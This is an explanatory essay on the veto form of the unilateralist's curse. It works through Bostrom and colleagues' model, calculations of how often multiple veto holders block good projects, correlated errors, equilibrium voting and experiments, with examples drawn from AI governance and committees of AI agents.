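# The veto form of the unilateralist's curse and who can block AI development

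## What is the unilateralist's curse, and how does a veto reverse it?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to err in one direction when any member can decide the outcome alone, using her own estimate, even if every member wants the common good. In the action form, any member can start a project, so the member with the most optimistic estimate decides and the group starts too many bad projects. The veto form reverses the error because any member can block a project, which leaves the decision to the most pessimistic member and causes the group to lose too many good projects.

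Short accounts of the unilateralist's curse often leave out the veto form. *Unilateralist's curse*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, defines the curse only for actors who can bring something about. Its examples are leaks about weapons technology, attempts to engineer the climate and the release of rabbits in Australia. The veto form bears directly on artificial intelligence because a single company, regulator, supplier or state may be able to stop a model that the others want built.

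### The winner's curse

The idea comes from the winner's curse in auctions, which three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, first described in 1971. The economist Thaler used their case to explain it in *The Winner's Curse* (1988). Several oil companies bid for the right to drill on one piece of land. The oil is worth the same to whichever company pumps it, but nobody knows how much is there, so each company asks its own experts. Their estimates are right on average but vary widely. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner's experts have usually guessed too high. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a company should feel "ill" after winning a tract against fifty others. More bidders make the problem worse because a larger group is more likely to include one wild overestimate.

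In the 1969 sale of drilling rights on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Thaler grants that such figures do not prove anyone irrational, but a classroom experiment he describes gives clearer evidence of overbidding. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8, to business students in Boston. Although the students' guesses at the value averaged only $5.13, the winning bids averaged $10.01 over 48 auctions, about $2 more than the objects were worth.

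All this depends on the item having what economists call a common value, meaning that it is worth the same to every bidder whatever each of them believes about it. *The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a raw diamond that several dealers want to cut and resell. If all the other dealers valued it lower, the winner has reason to worry that he overestimated it. In a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity, by contrast, the dinner's value to a bidder depends on her own taste, so she learns nothing about it from the others' low bids and has made no mistake by winning.

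### When any one actor can start a project

The Oxford researchers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, extended this reasoning from buying things for oneself to making decisions that affect everybody. In one of their examples, each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols, fine particles that reflect sunlight. Each nation decides separately. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average global temperature drops by almost a degree. All twenty nations followed their best estimates, but only one nation's estimate affected the climate. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that if most cities could afford such a programme, one of them would almost certainly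 start it, even if most of the world thought it a terrible idea.

The paper also gives historical examples. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, as many others could have done before him, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which perhaps four governments knew and had each kept secret. Only the rabbit release was clearly a mistake, since Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too early to judge the magazine's decision. Austin was looking forward to hunting the rabbits, so he was not acting purely out of concern for the common good.

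The model behind these stories has *N* actors and a project whose true value, *V*\*, is positive if the project would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. Nobody knows *V*\*. Each actor forms an estimate, *V*\* + *d*, where *d* is her own random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The project therefore happens whenever the highest of the *N* estimates is above zero. If *V*\* is negative, the result is a mistaken start.

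The argument assumes that all the actors want the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), takes the common good to depend at least partly on the wellbeing of everyone who matters morally, but does not settle how to add that wellbeing up. The argument also assumes that the project's true value is the same for all the actors and does not depend on who carries it out. Finally, it assumes that the actors' errors in estimating this value are independent, so that one actor's mistake does not make another's more likely, and that the errors are not biased in either direction.

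The actors are also naive. Each acts on her own estimate without considering what she could infer if her choice is decisive, meaning that it changes the outcome given what the others do. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay that applies voting theory to the problem, disputes this assumption. It argues that naive behaviour is not an equilibrium, since an actor who expected the others to be naive would do better to behave differently herself.

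Real people seem to be at least partly naive. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, some with elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. In each, everyone who could bring about an event had the same goal but different information. Participants often acted when the event looked only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more, and overall they acted too often. Reluctance to bear sole blame for a bad result reduced this excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

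### When any one actor can stop it

Bostrom and colleagues introduce the veto form with a Norse myth. The goddess Hel promises to release the dead god Baldr from the underworld if all things, living and dead, will weep for him. All of them do except one giantess, Þökk, so Baldr stays in the underworld. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling". One member can do the same by staying away from a committee that needs everyone present to make a decision, as can one signatory by not ratifying a treaty that takes effect only when all have ratified it. A veto holder is anyone who can block a project regardless of what the others want.

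The paper calls spoiling "formally equivalent" to the action form, "with merely the sign reversed". If a project is worth *V*\*, then keeping the status quo is worth −*V*\* by comparison. A veto holder who estimates the project's value at *V*\* + *d*, where *d* is her error, therefore values the block at −*V*\* − *d*, and she blocks if that number is above zero. Any one actor can block, and the actor who rates the block highest is the one who rates the project lowest. Because the errors are symmetric around zero, −*d* has the same distribution as *d*. So the result for twenty nations that can each cool the planet also applies, with the signs reversed, to twenty nations that can each forbid it.

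Suppose a project's true value is +1, and five veto holders estimate it at 2.3, 1.5, 1.0, 0.4 and −0.2. Their average is exactly right, and four of them want to proceed, but the fifth stops the project. This is a mistaken block, because the project would have done more good than harm. If every sign is reversed, the true value is −1 and four actors rightly want to leave the project alone, but the fifth, who estimates its value at +0.2, starts it alone.

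Bostrom and colleagues call the curse in a sense the obverse of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that a group of independent and moderately reliable judges gets closer to the truth as it grows. The theorem works because errors cancel when the group pools its judgments. Under a veto, errors don't cancel because only the lowest estimate counts, and adding a veto holder can lower that estimate but never raise it. For the same reason, a veto protects well against starting harmful projects, since one gets through only if every veto holder overrates it.

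The best-known veto in politics belongs to the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each can block any non-procedural resolution. The Soviet Union used its veto in the Council's early years to keep applicants out of the United Nations, the United States has used its veto to protect Israel from criticism, and Russia and China have used theirs over Syria. The structure of this veto fits the model, but it is doubtful that the members' motives do. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some of these vetoes reflect national interests and suggest that others may reflect honest differences about the common good. Their evidence is that the United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by saying that the text would hinder peace talks. This is weak evidence, because a government that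 only wanted to shield an ally would say the same thing.

The myth has a similar flaw. Snorri Sturluson, the medieval Icelandic author who tells it, adds that people took the giantess for the god Loki in disguise, and Loki had arranged Baldr's death. A duller example comes closer to the model. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an explainer for effective altruists, a grant needs the consent of all ten managers of a fund; nine are in favour, one is against, and the applicant gets nothing. It is easy to believe that all ten want the same thing and that one of them has misjudged the proposal. (Or the nine have. The curse is a tendency over many decisions, and the lone objector is sometimes right.)

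The model can explain obstruction without the usual appeal to selfishness or temperament. Selfish vetoes do exist, but they are a different problem. When a state blocks a resolution that would hurt it, the others' disagreement gives it no reason to think it has made an error, as with the bidder at the charity dinner. Better information would not change its vote, but it might well change the vote of an honest veto holder who had misread the evidence.

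The veto holder at −0.2 need not be a gloomy person. She had the lowest estimate this time, and somebody else will have it on the next project. If she were replaced by a more cheerful colleague, the decision would pass to whoever was then lowest. A group of habitual pessimists would block more than a balanced group, but their bias would add to the problem the veto already creates. Mild optimism doesn't cure that problem either. The Boston students guessed low, and their auctions still produced winners who overpaid. By the same logic, a board whose members all lean towards yes can still block good projects if it has enough members and their errors are large enough.

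### Later names for the veto form

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, called the veto form the "bureaucrat's curse" in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), crediting Nick Beckstead. The movement had suddenly gained a lot of money, and MacAskill thought it was more likely to fail by doing too little than by doing harm. He was describing people who ask others about a plan, hear one strong objection, and feel it would be irresponsible to continue, even when they should. The objector has no formal power, but the planner gives her a veto by treating her objection as final. MacAskill recommended following the median view rather than the most hopeful or most fearful one.

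MacAskill also pointed out that people are criticized for projects that go wrong but hardly ever for failing to start good ones, a pressure that the 2016 model leaves out. His evidence that effective altruists were too cautious was mostly his own impression. Much of his confidence also came from the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed six months after the post, a possibility he had mentioned. None of this affects the logic of the veto form, though it is a reminder that caution can also be right.

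The name "heckler's veto" for the veto form of the curse comes from a 2020 argument about censorship. The phrase usually describes someone who silences a speaker by shouting or by taking loud offence. A critic on an internet forum suspected that people were invoking the unilateralist's curse to justify suppressing writing they disliked, and replied that the argument also applies to suppression. A review board member who can block a text that all the other reviewers would pass is acting alone, just like an author who publishes against everyone's advice. The name fits the model badly, since the model assumes that everyone involved cares about the common good and a heckler may not.

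*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses "flipside" of the curse in another sense, to mean that if one state finds a way to handle the alignment problem (how to make AI systems do what people intend) and shares it, other states are likely to adopt it. Here too a single actor changes the outcome for everyone, but it does so by sharing a solution, without blocking anyone.

### What counts as the project

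Blocking a project is itself an act, so whether a case is the action form or the veto form depends on what one calls the project. Suppose that several states could each destroy a rival's data centre, the building full of computers where a company trains its AI models. The attackers' project is the attack. Any one of them can start it, so this is the action form, and the state that thinks best of attacking decides. The owner's project is the AI model, which can go ahead only if all of those states hold back. Each state therefore has a veto, and the one that thinks worst of the model decides. The two descriptions match exactly only if the attack does nothing but stop the model. In practice an attack could also start a war, so a state may think the model harmful but the attack worse.

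The distinction between the action form and the veto form matters more with agreements. Armstrong doubts that a city or a small state would start a planet-wide project alone, because in his experience such matters are negotiated at length until every powerful actor at least grudgingly accepts the result. That would be a fair answer to the action form. But requiring every powerful actor's consent gives each of them a veto, and what that veto protects depends on what they are negotiating.

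Suppose a treaty to ban superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, needs the signature of every major state. The state with the lowest opinion of the ban then decides whether it passes, and that will often be the state with the highest hopes for AI. A veto favours whatever happens when the parties fail to agree, which is not always the cautious outcome. As long as companies may build superintelligence unless a treaty forbids it, a veto over the ban favours development. If the law instead forbade companies to build it until every major state had approved, the same requirement of unanimous consent would favour restraint.

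## How often does a veto block a project that is worth doing?

If each of five veto holders independently has about a one-in-six chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, together they will block it more often than not. The chance of a block depends on the number of holders, the size of their errors and whether they tend to make the same errors.

### From one holder's mistakes to the group's

A veto holder who estimates a project's value at *V*\* + *d* blocks a good project when her error *d* is lower than −*V*\*. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is lower than *x*, she makes this mistake with probability *F*(−*V*\*).

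The project goes ahead only if every holder lets it through. One holder does so with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*\*). Since the errors are independent, these probabilities multiply, and all *N* holders let it through with probability (1 − *F*(−*V*\*))ᴺ. In every other case at least one of them blocks, so:

probability of a mistaken block = 1 − (1 − *F*(−*V*\*))ᴺ

The 2013 working paper by Bostrom and colleagues gives this expression in an endnote for the chance that at least one of *N* actors misjudges a good project. The paper then sets it aside because, in the action form, one actor's excessive caution does no harm if another goes ahead.

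Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. Suppose also that the project is worth 1. Only the ratio of the project's value to the usual size of the errors matters. A single holder mistakenly blocks the project if her error is below −1, which has a probability of 15.9%. The table shows what happens as the number of holders grows, and how the same people would treat a bad project worth −1.

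| Veto holders | Chance that they block a good project (worth 1) | Chance that they let a bad project through (worth −1) | Average distance of the lowest estimate below the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0 |
| 2 | 29.2% | 2.5% | 0.56 |
| 3 | 40.4% | 0.4% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 49.9% | 0.06% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 57.8% | 0.01% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 82.2% | under 0.0001% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 96.8% | under 0.0001% | 1.87 |

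Adding a second veto holder makes a mistaken block about 13 percentage points more likely and a mistaken start about 13 points less likely. The trade-off gets worse with each further holder. The fifth adds another 8 points to the chance of blocking a good project, but lowers the chance of letting a bad one through only from 0.06% to 0.01%. That may still be worthwhile if the bad project would be a catastrophe.

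Bostrom and colleagues wrote in 2016 that, in the action form, the chance that someone mistakenly starts a project worth −1 passes 50% "for just four agents". Their formula gives 49.9% for four agents, as in the table, and passes 50% only with five. The difference doesn't affect their argument.

As the number of veto holders grows, the chance that at least one of them mistakenly blocks a good project approaches certainty, even if each is usually right. The 2013 paper proves the equivalent result for the action form, with an exception that also applies to vetoes. Nobody blocks the project if holders' errors are limited in size and the project is so good that even the worst possible error would leave a holder's estimate of its value above zero.

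### Better judges and better projects

If we know how often each actor errs, we can put that figure straight into the formula without assuming a bell curve. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, gives an example in which ten organisations each judge a tricky proposal correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is only about 35%. If internal and outside criticism of their reasoning cut each one's error rate to 3%, the chance would rise to about 74%. The essay is about organisations that can each start something, but the arithmetic is the same for a veto. Ten equally reliable veto holders would block a good proposal 65% of the time before the criticism and 26% after it.

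Accuracy affects the group's chance of a mistaken block more than a single holder's record might suggest. In the bell-curve example, halving every holder's typical error lowers the chance that at least one of five holders mistakenly blocks the project from 57.8% to 10.9%. If instead one of the five makes errors twice as large as the others do, the chance rises from 57.8% to 65%. The other four can't make up for her errors, however skilled they are, because they can't overrule her.

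Doubling the project's value reduces the chance of a mistaken block exactly as much as halving the errors. Five holders block 57.8% of projects worth 1, but only 10.9% of those worth 2 and less than 1% of those worth 3. They block 84% of projects worth 0.5, but each of those blocks loses less value. The expected loss, which is the chance of a mistaken block multiplied by the value lost, is greatest for five holders when a project is worth about 1. The case in the table is therefore close to the worst one for a veto, and the curse is a much smaller problem for a group that considers only outstanding projects.

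The 57.8% is the share of good projects that the group blocks, not the share of its vetoes that are mistaken. The second figure depends on how many of the proposals are good. Suppose half are worth 1 and the other half −1. Five holders then block almost all the bad ones and more than half of the good ones, so about 37% of their vetoes are mistakes. That share rises to 84% if nine proposals in ten are good, and falls to 6% if only one in ten is. A group that sees mostly bad proposals can therefore make few mistaken vetoes and still block most of the good ones.

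### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Although no holder is biased, the lowest of five estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. For a project worth 1, the average lowest estimate is therefore slightly negative, at −0.16. The lowest estimate in the earlier example, −0.2, was close to this average.

The same effect occurs when one person chooses among several options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect some disappointment. In its example, reproduced in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimates of them are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. With the sign reversed, this is the figure for three veto holders in the table. A veto group has several estimates of one project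 rather than one estimate for each of several options, but in both cases somebody acts on the most extreme estimate.

Most mistaken blocks come from a single objection. When a group of five holders blocks a project worth 1, exactly one of them objects 69% of the time, while the other four favor going ahead. A majority vote would reject such a project only 3.1% of the time. The holders' combined information is nearly always enough to judge the project correctly, since the average of their five estimates would fall below zero only 1.3% of the time.

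The curse requires at least two actors who can each block a project alone, so it doesn't affect a sole veto holder. She still makes mistakes, but she blocks 15.9% of projects worth 1 and lets through the same share of those worth −1. She may be careless, badly informed or too powerful, but the curse gives no reason to think that she blocks too often. Having a dozen advisers doesn't change this, as long as she doesn't treat any one objection as final.

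### When the holders make the same mistakes

The assumption that errors are independent is the most likely to fail in practice. People who judge the same project usually read the same reports, consult the same experts and have learned the same theories. The economists who advised different governments in 2007, just before the financial crisis, had all seen the same reassuring bank balance sheets, so they could make the same mistake without talking to one another.

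Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors in courtrooms and members of many expert panels normally base their votes on one shared body of evidence. If that evidence misleads, adding jurors doesn't help. A veto holder's error may likewise come from misleading evidence, which affects every holder, or from misreading the evidence, which affects only her. Only misreading makes one holder's estimate lower than another's, so only misreading contributes to the curse.

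When veto holders tend to make the same mistakes, they block fewer good projects but let more bad ones through. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) contains a small example that shows how large this effect can be. The example is about AI systems that have to guess what their teammates want, but the arithmetic is general. Suppose two veto holders each misjudge a project 20% of the time. Either of them can wrongly block a good project, so it is blocked 36% of the time if their errors are independent and 20% of the time if they always err together. A bad project gets through only if both misjudge it, which happens 4% of the time if their errors are independent and 20% of the time if they always err together.

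Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each member's judgment as a combination of a component common to all members and one of her own. The correlation between two members' errors is 0 if they share nothing and 1 if they share everything. Li and Hai prove that as this correlation rises, a group of any size that needs unanimous approval accepts more good proposals and more bad ones. By their formula, five veto holders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 block a project worth 1 about 41% of the time, compared with 57.8% if their errors are independent. The same five holders also approve about 1.5% of projects worth −1, roughly 150 times the rate for independent errors.

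At a correlation of 1, the holders all have the same estimate, and the chance of a mistaken block returns to 15.9%, however many holders there are. The group then judges exactly as well as one person, without the curse or the extra protection of multiple vetoes. If errors are only partly shared, the curse is slowed but not stopped. Twenty holders with a correlation of 0.5 still block about 65% of projects worth 1, and Li and Hai prove that a group that requires unanimity ends up rejecting everything as it keeps growing, unless the correlation is perfect.

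Li and Hai measured how alike AI models' judgments are, using 174,384 votes that 28 language models cast on whether to accept items such as computer programs and answers to mathematics problems. Among openly downloadable models from different families, the correlation averaged about 0.6. Repeated answers from the same model had a typical correlation close to 1, so a company that gave each of five copies of a model a veto would usually gain little over asking one copy. These were short questions with known answers. Governments or company boards judging a new technology might agree more than the models did, or less, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure this, because the true value of most blocked projects never becomes known.

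A bias that all the holders share differs from a shared error because it shifts their estimates in the same direction every time, whereas a shared error may change direction from one project to the next. Suppose that everyone undervalues every project by 0.5. Five holders with otherwise independent errors then block 84% of projects worth 1, and a sole holder blocks 31%, up from 15.9% without the bias. Bostrom and colleagues call the effect of such a bias "unrelated to the curse", since it would mislead even a single actor. It also needs a different remedy, because taking the veto away from four of the five holders would end the curse but not the bias.

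The two faults can also partly cancel each other. The 2013 paper notes that, in the action form, the curse could offset a group's pessimism, but suggests this may be rare. By the same reasoning, a veto could usefully restrain people who are too optimistic. If five veto holders all overvalue every project by 0.5, they block 29% of projects worth 1, about half as many as unbiased holders would. They still let through only 0.3% of projects worth −1.

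## What should a veto holder do, knowing that others can also block?

A veto holder should block a project less readily than she would if the decision were hers alone. Her veto changes the outcome only if every other holder would let the project through, so she can ask whether the project would still be bad if all the others were willing to go ahead.

A veto holder should often let a project through even when her own evidence is against it, because the others' consent is evidence in its favour. Suppose three holders each receive an independent signal of whether a project is good or bad. Each signal is right 75% of the time, and beforehand the project is as likely to be good as bad. If one holder gets a bad signal, that signal alone makes the project 75% likely to be bad, so a naive holder blocks it. But if the other two act on their signals, her veto changes the outcome only when both of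 their signals are good. Two good signals and one bad one make the project 75% likely to be good, so she should let it through. With fifteen holders, fourteen good signals and one bad one make the odds about 1.6 million to one in the project's favour.

This reasoning only requires the veto holder to believe that the others are about as reliable as she is and that they outnumber her.

Experienced bidders protect themselves from the winner's curse by bidding what the item would be worth if they turned out to have won, which is less than their first estimate. Bostrom and colleagues recommend the equivalent for anyone who can start or block a project alone. A veto holder should estimate the project's value on the assumption that she is the most pessimistic of the group and everybody else wants to proceed. Armstrong gives the same advice in a parenthesis, writing that when any of many actors could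 block a project, "they should conversely increase their estimation of benefit".

### How large the correction should be

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the correction for a simple case. The true values of projects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so good and bad projects are equally common. Each actor's estimate contains an independent error with the same standard deviation. All the actors know this and use the same threshold. In the action form, an actor should start a project only if her estimate is above the best threshold, which is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The signs are reversed in the veto form, so two veto holders should block only if their estimates are below about −0.54, and four only if theirs are below about −1. A sole holder should block whenever her estimate is below zero.

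In the earlier example of five holders, the holder with the lowest estimate, −0.2, blocked a good project. The corrected threshold for five holders is below −1, so she would have let the project through if she had used it.

The correction gives up some protection against bad projects. Four naive holders block about half of projects worth 1 and let through almost none worth −1. If each instead blocks only when their own estimate is below −1, together they block 8.8% of the good projects and let through 6.3% of the bad ones. Both error rates are lower than a sole holder's, which is 15.9% for each kind of project.

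The right threshold also depends on what the other holders do. With two holders, each should set her threshold at −0.54 if the other does the same. If the other naively blocks everything she rates below zero, her consent is stronger evidence, and the threshold should drop to about −0.84. If the other approves everything without evaluating it, her consent is not evidence, and the threshold should be zero.

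### When every holder makes the correction

The argument is unstable when everyone follows it, because the others' consent may then carry no information. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* describes this problem in the action form, and it works the same way for a veto. A holder with an unfavorable signal considers blocking. But her veto matters only if all the others approve, in which case she has probably missed something, so she decides to approve too. The others can reason the same way, however, and will approve whatever their signals were. Their approval therefore tells her nothing, and she should trust her own signal and block. But if everyone does that, approval becomes informative again and the reasoning starts over.

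Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, studied this problem in juries that must be unanimous to convict, so each juror can veto a conviction. They looked for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no juror can do better by changing only her own. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all jurors follow the same strategy, jurors whose evidence points to innocence sometimes still vote to convict.

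We can find the equivalent for veto holders by considering fifteen of them, each with a signal that is right 75% of the time. Good and bad projects are equally likely, and blocking a good project is as bad as letting a bad one through. A holder never blocks after a good signal and blocks with probability *b* after a bad one. She gets a bad signal about a good project 25% of the time, so she lets a good project through with probability 1 − 0.25*b* and a bad one with probability 1 − 0.75*b*.

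A holder with a bad signal has no reason to choose at random unless blocking and approving look equally good to her. They do when:

0.25 × (1 − 0.25*b*)¹⁴ = 0.75 × (1 − 0.75*b*)¹⁴

The left side is the probability that she gets a bad signal about a good project and the other fourteen let the project through. The right side is the same probability for a bad project. Rearranging gives (1 − 0.25*b*) / (1 − 0.75*b*) = 3^(1/14), or about 1.082, so *b* is 0.145 and a holder with a bad signal blocks only 14.5% of the time.

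The group lets a good project through with probability (1 − 0.25 × 0.145)¹⁵, or about 57%, and a bad one with probability (1 − 0.75 × 0.145)¹⁵, or about 18%. The table compares this with other ways the same people could decide.

| How fifteen holders decide | Good projects blocked | Bad projects let through |
|---|---|---|
| Each naively follows her own signal | 98.7% | about one in a billion |
| Each allows for being decisive (equilibrium) | 43% | 18% |
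| One of them decides for all | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The correction saves more than half of the good projects, but if good and bad projects are equally common, the group is still wrong about 30% of the time, compared with 25% for any one member deciding alone. The holders reason correctly, but the rule lets each of them say only yes or no, so nearly everything they know between them goes unused.

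Adding holders doesn't help either. In equilibrium, a group of two or more holders blocks between 42% and 44% of good projects, whatever its size. The share of bad projects it passes rises from 6% with two holders to 11% with three, and approaches 19% in very large groups. Feddersen and Pesendorfer warned of the same problem in juries that must be unanimous, where a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant. More accurate signals reduce these errors, but even if signals are right 90% of the time, a very large group blocks 24% of good projects and passes 8% of bad ones.

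Corrected thresholds worked much better for the four holders with numerical estimates, who made fewer mistakes of both kinds than a sole holder. They could save their vetoes for projects that looked terrible. A holder whose signal is only "good" or "bad" can't tell a strong objection from a weak one, so she has to limit her vetoes at random. Real judgments come in degrees, so nobody should take the 14.5% as advice to veto at random. Instead, a holder should save her veto for strong objections and count the consent only of people who might have refused.

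This second condition often fails. When a form needs ten signatures, each person may sign because nine others will check it. Approval also means little if someone has pressured the people giving it. *When Consensus Acquits* examines courts whose judges an outside party can capture. It defends a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, that acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Captured judges would vote unanimously whether or not the defendant was guilty, so a single dissent makes the other votes more believable. For a veto holder, unanimous approval from people who all answer to the same boss may be about as much evidence as one approval.

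### Do people reason like this?

Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa tested whether people can work out what they should infer if their vote is decisive. In their 2014 experiment, which *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) describes, a ball was drawn at random from a jar of ten red and blue balls, and three players voted on its colour. Two players were computers, and the human's vote mattered only if the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue. A person who realised this would always vote blue, even if nine of the ten balls were red.

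Most subjects failed to do so when everybody voted at once, but most got it right when they voted after the computers and could see how the computers had voted. The computers had no motives to guess at, so doubts about the other players are unlikely to explain the failure. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) traces both this mistake and the winner's curse to difficulty in reasoning about a situation that has not happened yet. A veto holder can avoid this difficulty by voting last. If she can't, she can imagine that everyone else has already approved.

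People facing a jury's problem did better in an earlier experiment. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000), groups of three or six decided by majority or by unanimity, some after a discussion and some without one. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. This roughly fits Feddersen and Pesendorfer's equilibrium, although the groups' final decisions fit it less well. When signals are right 75% of the time, the equilibrium predicts that about 30% of people with evidence of innocence will vote to convict in groups of three, and 64% in groups of six.

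The two experiments are not easy to reconcile. We can't tell from a vote against one's own evidence why the person cast it, and some subjects in the jury experiment may have done so because they expected the others to know better, without thinking about when their own votes would count. Esponda and Vespa's design isolates that reasoning about when a vote counts, and most of their subjects failed to do it.

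The experiments by Lewis and colleagues, which had 1,518 participants in all, are the most direct laboratory test of the unilateralist's curse. Baldava describes the rules of one of them in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of that experiment. One of two boxes, A or B, holds a prize. Each player gets a private hint about which box it is and knows how reliable the hint is, from 51% to 100%. The group must open box B if at least one player insists on it, and otherwise opens box A.

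The game also works as a test of vetoes, since a player who insists on B blocks A. She should insist only if her hint is strong, and the more players there are, the stronger it should be. In Baldava's simulation, the best threshold is about 75% reliability in a group of three and 96% in a group of forty. Real players hardly adjusted to group size. Baldava's approximation of their behaviour, based on the study's data, puts their threshold at about 76% in groups of three and 77% in groups of forty. Raising the prize from one cent to a dollar added about four points.

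The players came close to the right answer in groups of three, probably by luck, but fell far short of it in large groups. They seem to have acted when they were "fairly sure", without considering how many others could overrule them.

People can learn the correction from experience when they get good feedback. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues that found impressively rational bidding by firms in federal auctions. An oil company that overpays for a tract eventually finds out how much oil is there, but a veto holder who wrongly blocks a project usually doesn't find out that she was wrong. Neither do the people who might blame her, so she could keep making the same mistake for her entire career.

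### The principle of conformity

Since few people will calculate how they should vote, Bostrom and colleagues propose a looser rule, the principle of conformity. Under this rule, anyone who acts for the common good and could start or block a project alone should become less likely to do so. The reduction should be large enough that, if everyone in the same position made it, the group could expect to start or block no more projects than it would without the curse. They suggest that people can comply by sharing reasons with the others, adjusting their own beliefs, or keeping their beliefs but deferring to the others when they act.

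#### Sharing reasons

Discussion addresses the cause of the problem, which is that each holder sees only part of the evidence, and it has good experimental support. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) had groups decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, and varied how far the members' interests conflicted. When members could not talk, the three rules produced significantly different outcomes, much as the theory predicts. When they could talk before voting, the differences shrank and groups did better under every rule. A group that pools what it knows tends to reach one view, so it matters less whether one member or a majority can block a decision.

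The result may apply less well to busy boards and governments. Saral (2022) points out that Goeree and Yariv's subjects gave up nothing by talking, whereas people usually have to give something up to communicate. The unanimity rule may also reduce discussion, because a veto holder who can simply say no has less need to persuade anybody. Feddersen told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

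Bostrom and colleagues add that the people involved may not know who the others are, that some information is too dangerous to spread, and that people often still disagree after a thorough briefing. The first problem is smaller for veto holders than for people who can start things. Nobody in 1859 could have listed everyone able to bring rabbits to Australia, but a treaty or a company's rules usually state whose consent a decision needs. Veto holders can therefore usually talk to each other before the vote, and one who blocks without doing so has skipped the easiest remedy.

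#### Adjusting beliefs

If talking fails, a holder can still treat the others' views as evidence. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and their conclusions are common knowledge among them. Veto holders who agreed in this way would all have the same estimate, so the curse would not arise. But real people start from different assumptions and seldom know one another's honest conclusions.

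Veto holders can use the corrected thresholds without communicating, but calculating them takes a lot of arithmetic. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people have limited powers of calculation, that a project's value rarely comes as a single number, and that the full method may usually be infeasible. A holder can still correct in the right direction without calculating the exact amount. She should require a stronger objection than she would if she were deciding alone, and a stronger one still if many careful people have already approved. If she suspects that they approved out of habit or because they were relying on her, she should correct less.

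#### Deferring in action

The remaining method, "comply in action, defy in thought", lets a holder keep her opinion while following a group norm about who may act. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately silly norm under which only the tallest member of the group acts on her own judgment. For vetoes, this would mean that only the tallest holder may block. The norm removes the curse because a tall person's errors are no more likely to be pessimistic than anyone else's, but it wastes what the others know, and no group would adopt it.

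More serious versions rely on institutions or votes. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced broadly agreed guidelines. Any laboratory could have gone ahead alone, so this was the action form of the curse, and deferring to the group solved it. Deferring to institutions helps less against vetoes, because institutions often create them. For example, the Security Council's rules allow a permanent member's ambassador to block a resolution, so deferring to those rules would not stop her from doing so.

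A veto holder could defer to the majority. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members vote and follow the result or, if they can't vote, that each imagines how the vote would go. A veto holder following this norm would block only if she thought most of the others would want to block too. Her guess needn't be perfect, because although people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them, a holder who knows she is unusually pessimistic will still block less often.

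Deciding whose votes should count is harder. If only those able to start a project may vote, the result can lean towards starting it, since people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means to do so. A vote among veto holders could lean the other way, because people who worry about a technology have more reason to seek a seat on the board that reviews it. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone competent to judge, or to everyone affected, but leave the question open.

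Deference also has a drawback that the other two methods avoid. If every holder follows the majority, the group in effect abolishes the veto and loses whatever protection it gave against a disaster that most of them failed to see. A holder who instead raises her standard of evidence can still block when her evidence is strong enough.

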